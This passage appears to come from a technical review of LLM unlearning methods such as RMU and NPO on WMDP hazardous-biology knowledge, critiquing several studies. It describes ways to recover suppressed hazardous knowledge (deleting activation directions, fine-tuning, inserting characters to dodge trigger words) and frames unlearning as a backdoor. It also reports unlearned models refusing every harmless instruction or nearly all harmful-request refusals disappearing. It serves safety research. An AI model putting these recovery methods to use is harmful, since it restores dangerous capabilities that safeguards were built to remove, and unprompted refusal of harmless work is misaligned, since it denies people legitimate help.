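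Two of their main diagnostics, centred kernel alignment and the cosine between the activations' main directions of variation, do not change when all the activations in a layer grow by the same factor. Their drift score can change when activations grow, but it also changes when they shift without growing. The larger drift at the high rate is therefore not direct evidence of norm inflation.

Recovery also depends on the method used. After unlearning caused a reversible collapse in performance, fine-tuning could restore it, but jailbreak prompts, quantization and worked examples in the prompt did not. A failed prompt attack is therefore poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

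### Six unlearned versions of one model

Most of these studies use TOFU or short texts. One researcher instead tested six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that others had trained to unlearn biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP. Two versions, unlearned with RMU or a variant, regained 57% and 61% of their lost WMDP accuracy when the researcher deleted a direction estimated from activations on forget text. The other four were unlearned with loss-based objectives, including IDK-AP, which trains the model to say that it doesn't know, and NPO-ILU, a variant of NPO.

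| Version | WMDP biology after unlearning | After deleting a direction | After fine-tuning on maths problems | MMLU before and after that fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | No confirmed gain | 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed gain | 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |

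Deleting a direction recovered 64% of the lost accuracy for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP. These are the best results from 16 combinations of layer and averaging method, so they are biased somewhat upward. Control directions, however, gave no significant recovery.

The model unlearned with GradDiff had fallen to chance on MMLU, and fine-tuning it on school maths problems more than doubled its score. The researcher attributed the model's WMDP gain to a general rise in capability. But maths problems can't teach the many subjects MMLU covers, so the fine-tuning probably reactivated knowledge the model still had, as in the reversible collapses that Xu and colleagues described.

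The NPO version still wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, even though its multiple-choice score had risen. The score depends only on the logits of A, B, C and D, so deleting a direction can give the correct letter the highest logit of the four while a meaningless token remains the most likely next word.

The researcher also read what the two RMU-type versions wrote on questions where deleting the direction had changed their answer. Only 40% to 47% of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them. Some of this incoherence existed before the deletion, since the share was only 60% to 63% even on questions the models had answered correctly all along. The benchmark score can therefore show that a model retains information about the right answer, but it overstates how much of that knowledge the model can put into words.

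## Tests on harmless prompts that contain forget-set words

If certain words trigger RMU's large vector, a harmless question that contains one of them should also get a bad answer. Łucki and colleagues saw this when they chatted with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The model talked normally about other harmless subjects, but when they asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, its answer reliably ended in gibberish. The answer began with sound advice to wash one's hands for at least 20 seconds, then degraded into a misspelling ("sananitizer"), a sentence about parts of a journey that may walk away, and finally a string of numbered fragments. Questions about viruses or pathogens had the same effect.

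The cause may be a feedback loop. A question about a mildly hazardous subject leads to an answer with more words from that subject, and each of these words further disturbs the residual stream. But errors could also pile up without new trigger words, because a language model's earlier output becomes part of its input, and any model continues garbled text badly. Having the original Zephyr continue the same half-garbled answer would help separate the two explanations.

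They also tried removing the trigger from hazardous questions. They inserted a space or a stray character wherever a token's activation at layer 7 aligned too closely with the direction RMU had added, repeating this until no token exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the RMU model's WMDP biology accuracy came within 2.2 points of the original model's on the same altered questions. Inserting characters at regular intervals made no significant difference. RMU's effect therefore depends partly on how words are spelled, as well as on the question's topic.

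### Replacing one wrong answer

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, measured the problem on MMLU. In each question, they replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in WMDP's forget texts. For example, a question about facial nerve damage had the virus as option C. An absurd option should make a question slightly easier, and the original Zephyr-7B's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 59.8%.

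They ran the same test on Zephyr models unlearned in nine ways. DPO again trains the model to prefer "I don't know" answers, and SimNPO is a version of NPO without the comparison with the original model. The retain term penalises either the KL divergence between the new and old predictions or the squared difference between their log-probabilities (MSE).

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with the forget word |
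|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| RSV | 28.4% | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| NPO, KL | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| NPO, MSE | 26.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| DPO, KL | 27.1% | 53.7% | 40.8% |
| DPO, MSE | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% |
| SimNPO, KL | 26.8% | 55.9% | 33.3% |
| SimNPO, MSE | 27.1% | 55.9% | 31.2% |

Every unlearned model did worse on these questions, although ordinary MMLU scores showed little damage. A model retrained without the forget texts should treat the virus as just another wrong option, so the drop is clear evidence that the unlearned models differ from a retrained one. It doesn't show whether the hazardous knowledge remains, because unlearning could erase that knowledge and also make the model perform worse when the word appears.

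RMU's model lost only about a third of its accuracy above chance. The model must choose its answer after reading all the options, so accuracy would have fallen to chance (25%) if the forget word had disabled everything after it. Tokens before the inserted word keep their normal activations, and later layers may still be able to read the question from them.

RMU did worse in other models. Llama 3 8B scored 34.4% on the altered questions after RMU, and Mistral-7B scored 27.2%. The two models also did poorly on MMLU's unaltered college biology questions, scoring 34.7% and 25.0%, so the problem would also affect ordinary biology questions that don't mention a virus.

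The models unlearned with preference losses, which set no target vector, mostly did worse than the RMU-type models, so trigger-word failure is not limited to methods that enlarge activations on purpose. The preference-loss models' activations may still have grown. Dang and colleagues added random noise to the input of layer 8 and measured how much the layer's derivatives changed. The change was much smaller in both groups of unlearned models than in the original. They interpret this as a sign that preference losses also fill activations with noise. Longer activation vectors would produce the same result, because noise of a given size barely changes the direction of a long vector. The result is therefore only an indirect hint of norm inflation.

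A sweep of RMU's settings gives more direct evidence that length matters. At layer 7, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as the steering coefficient $c$, or the multiplier $\beta$ in Adaptive RMU, increased. The paper recommends unlearning at early layers because later layers need a larger $c$. But activations are also longer in later layers, so a larger $c$ there need not dilute the original content more than a small $c$ does in early layers.

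### Which words act as triggers

The forget texts contain many ordinary words, so appearing in them can't be enough to make a word a trigger. To find out which tokens reduce accuracy, Dang and colleagues took pairs of adjacent tokens from the forget texts and scored each pair by how closely its meaning matched that of the whole document. They then inserted pairs with high, middling and low scores into MMLU questions. The closer the match, the more accuracy fell. The effect thus seems to grow with a pair's closeness to the document's topic, which fits the way the answer about bacteria gradually degraded better than an on-off trigger does.

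The RMU model's accuracy fell as the inserted phrases got longer, from 52.7% with closely matching sequences of 2 tokens to 48.3% with 4, 44.6% with 8 and 41.8% with 16. The single term "SARS-CoV-2" had lowered it to 47.3%, a larger drop than a typical on-topic pair of tokens caused. The accuracy of NPO with the KL retain term stayed between 24.6% and 31.2% at every length, so it had little room to fall further.

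### Unlearning as a planted trigger

Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model on examples that pair a secret trigger with a chosen output. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In their comparison, the forget set is the poisoned data, its tokens are the triggers, and RMU's target $c\,u$ is the attacker's chosen output. The retain set is the clean data that keeps the model's behavior normal when no trigger appears.

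They point out that unlearning, unlike planting a backdoor, teaches the model no new malicious skill. A backdoor's designer also picks a rare trigger so that nobody sets it off by accident, whereas nobody picks the triggers in unlearning, so they include words that ordinary users type. The comparison explains why the model fails on harmless questions. It also predicts that the knowledge stays in the model, hidden behind the trigger, but the failures alone can't confirm this, and the evidence for it comes from recovery tests.

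Their mathematical version is weaker than the analogy. They assume that a forget word shifts the activation by small Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\eta$ in each coordinate, and conclude that the output also shifts by Gaussian noise. As support, they plot the shifts along the two main directions of variation and find them centred near zero. But the standard way to compute these directions subtracts the average shift first, so the plot would be centred near zero even if every shift shared a large vector.

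Their recovery test also fits a shared vector better than separate noise for each forget word. When they repeated the layer-by-layer deletion on their own RMU model, its WMDP biology accuracy rose from 28.0% to 64.0%, compared with 64.5% for the original model. If each forget word had added noise in a different direction, deleting one direction per layer would have removed very little of it.

### Adding noise to the retain targets

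Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, changes only the retain part of training. It adds a random Gaussian vector $\delta$, with variance $\nu$ in each coordinate, to the activations on retain text at one layer of the frozen reference model. For RMU, the trained model must match the noisy activation. For preference losses, the noise passes through the remaining layers, and the trained model must match the resulting logits. This is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances on retain text, and it needs no extra passes through the model.

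On Zephyr-7B, the accuracy gains on questions with the forget word were large for some methods and small for others:

| Method | Change on MMLU with the forget word | Change on WMDP |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | +5.0 points | +1.6 points |
| Adaptive RMU | +13.3 | +1.4 |
| RSV | +7.6 | +1.2 |
| NPO, KL | +18.6 | +0.5 |
| NPO, MSE | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| DPO, KL | +6.3 | +1.1 |
| DPO, MSE | +31.1 | +3.3 |
| SimNPO, KL | +8.6 | +0.8 |
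| SimNPO, MSE | +21.3 | +1.6 |

Ordinary MMLU accuracy changed by less than one point in every case. On Llama 3 8B, the noise brought RMU's college biology score from 34.7% back up to 60.4%. It did not help RMU against the longer phrases, however, where accuracy fell by 0.6, 0.8, 1.8 and 0.4 points.

It is not obvious why the noise should help RMU at all. If $h$ is the trained model's activation and $h^0$ the reference model's, the expected retain loss is

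$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\|h-(h^0+\delta)\|^2 = \|h-h^0\|^2 + d\,\nu .$$

The extra term $d\,\nu$ doesn't depend on the trained weights, so the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged and only makes individual steps more erratic. The Adam optimiser, which they used, moves less in any consistent direction when gradients are erratic, so the noise may work partly by weakening the forgetting updates. The rise in WMDP accuracy fits this explanation. With $\nu = 0.03$, the value they chose for RMU, the noise vector has a length of about 11 in Zephyr's 4,096 dimensions, compared with 6.5 for the target vector.

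Weaker forgetting can't be the whole explanation. With Adaptive RMU, dropout, a standard technique that randomly zeroes some inputs during training, gave nearly the same WMDP score as the noise (29.4% against 30.0%) but a much lower score on the altered questions (40.4% against 56.6%). In another experiment, though, the noise clearly undid the unlearning. RMU with $c = 150$ made a Llama 2 7B model trained on BBC news articles lose most of what it knew, including what it was meant to keep. Its overlap with the right answers was 13.7 on the forget set and 18.0 on the retain set. With noise, the two scores rose to 53.9 and 51.0, and the forget score was not far below the 64.2 the model had before unlearning.

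They also offer a theorem about how often the noise cancels the effect of a forget word, meaning that the word no longer raises the loss. If $r$ is the size of the loss gradient with the forget word divided by its size without it, they give the probability as

$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1+r}\right].$$

This can never exceed one half, so it guarantees little. In the proof, $1+r$ should be $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, because the noise terms are independent and their variances add. The theorem also treats the trained model's activations as random, although the noise is present only during training. It predicts that more noise always helps, with the benefit approaching a limit, but in the experiments accuracy on the altered questions rose with $\nu$ and then fell.

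Training with noise has other drawbacks. Models trained this way recovered the forgotten knowledge faster when fine-tuned on forget texts, and tended to recover more of it when fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. Each method also needs its own search for a good noise level, which Dang and colleagues acknowledge would take a lot of compute for very large models.

### Side behaviours from the choice of vector

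All these tests used a random target vector or none. *Beyond Forgetting*, revised in November 2026, tested the truthfulness vector and several other directions with known meanings, which makes it possible to see where the vector has an effect. Each direction comes from a linear probe trained to distinguish two kinds of prompt, such as true and false answers. Training then moves forget-text activations toward their original value plus $c$ times that direction, as in RSV.

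The unlearned models behaved differently on tasks that have nothing to do with biology or hacking:

| Behaviour and direction | Model | Original | Random vector | Chosen vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA, truthfulness | Zephyr-7B | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Same | Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 28.6% | 34.1% |
| Negative film reviews labelled positive, positive sentiment | Zephyr-7B | 13.3% | 16.8% | 44.9% |
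| Same | Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 5.6% | 32.5% |
| Refusals of harmless instructions, refusal | Zephyr-7B | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| Same | Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Naming a country's capital without being told the task, task instruction | Zephyr-7B | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% |
| School maths problems, worked examples | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 6.8% | 47.2% |

The Llama 3 model refused every harmless instruction, yet its MMLU accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%. MMLU compares only the logits of four answer letters, so it does not measure refusals. The refusal count relies on matching stock phrases, so it may include some responses that went on to help. Even so, the vector evidently affected responses to prompts with no hazardous words. The retain term may have failed to prevent this because the Wikipedia retain texts look little like instructions to a chatbot.

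Qwen improved most at maths, but its MMLU accuracy fell from 71.8% to 58.7%. It also forgot less than the other models, with WMDP accuracy falling only from 64.4% to 41.6%. On Zephyr, the same kind of vector barely affected maths.

Adding the chosen vector to every activation at run time, without any training, also changed TruthfulQA scores, but WMDP and MMLU accuracy either stayed the same or fell together. The selectivity therefore comes from training, which teaches the early layers when to add the vector. The side behaviours show that the layers learn this only loosely.

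In one ablation, the cosine similarity between the original and unlearned Zephyr activations on WMDP text was 0.11 when the random vector stayed fixed during training. If unlearning left the original activation intact and added a vector perpendicular to it, the added vector was about nine times as long as the original activation. When training drew a new random vector at every step, the similarity stayed at 0.98 and WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%.

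A second version of the method subtracts $c$ times the activation's component along the direction instead of adding the direction. With the refusal direction, it cut Llama 3's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. This version can still inflate the activation's norm. Setting $c = 1$ removes the component and shortens the activation, but values above 2 reverse the component and make it longer than it was originally.

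*Beyond Forgetting* acknowledges that both versions may only mask knowledge. Its results contradict its claim that task vectors leave unrelated tasks unaffected. Zephyr named capitals correctly 24.6% of the time before unlearning, but only 0.7% to 8.4% of the time after unlearning with vectors for other tasks. A random vector can do more damage. After unlearning with one, a Mistral-7B model answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93.2% of positive film reviews, a task the original model got right 89.8% of the time.
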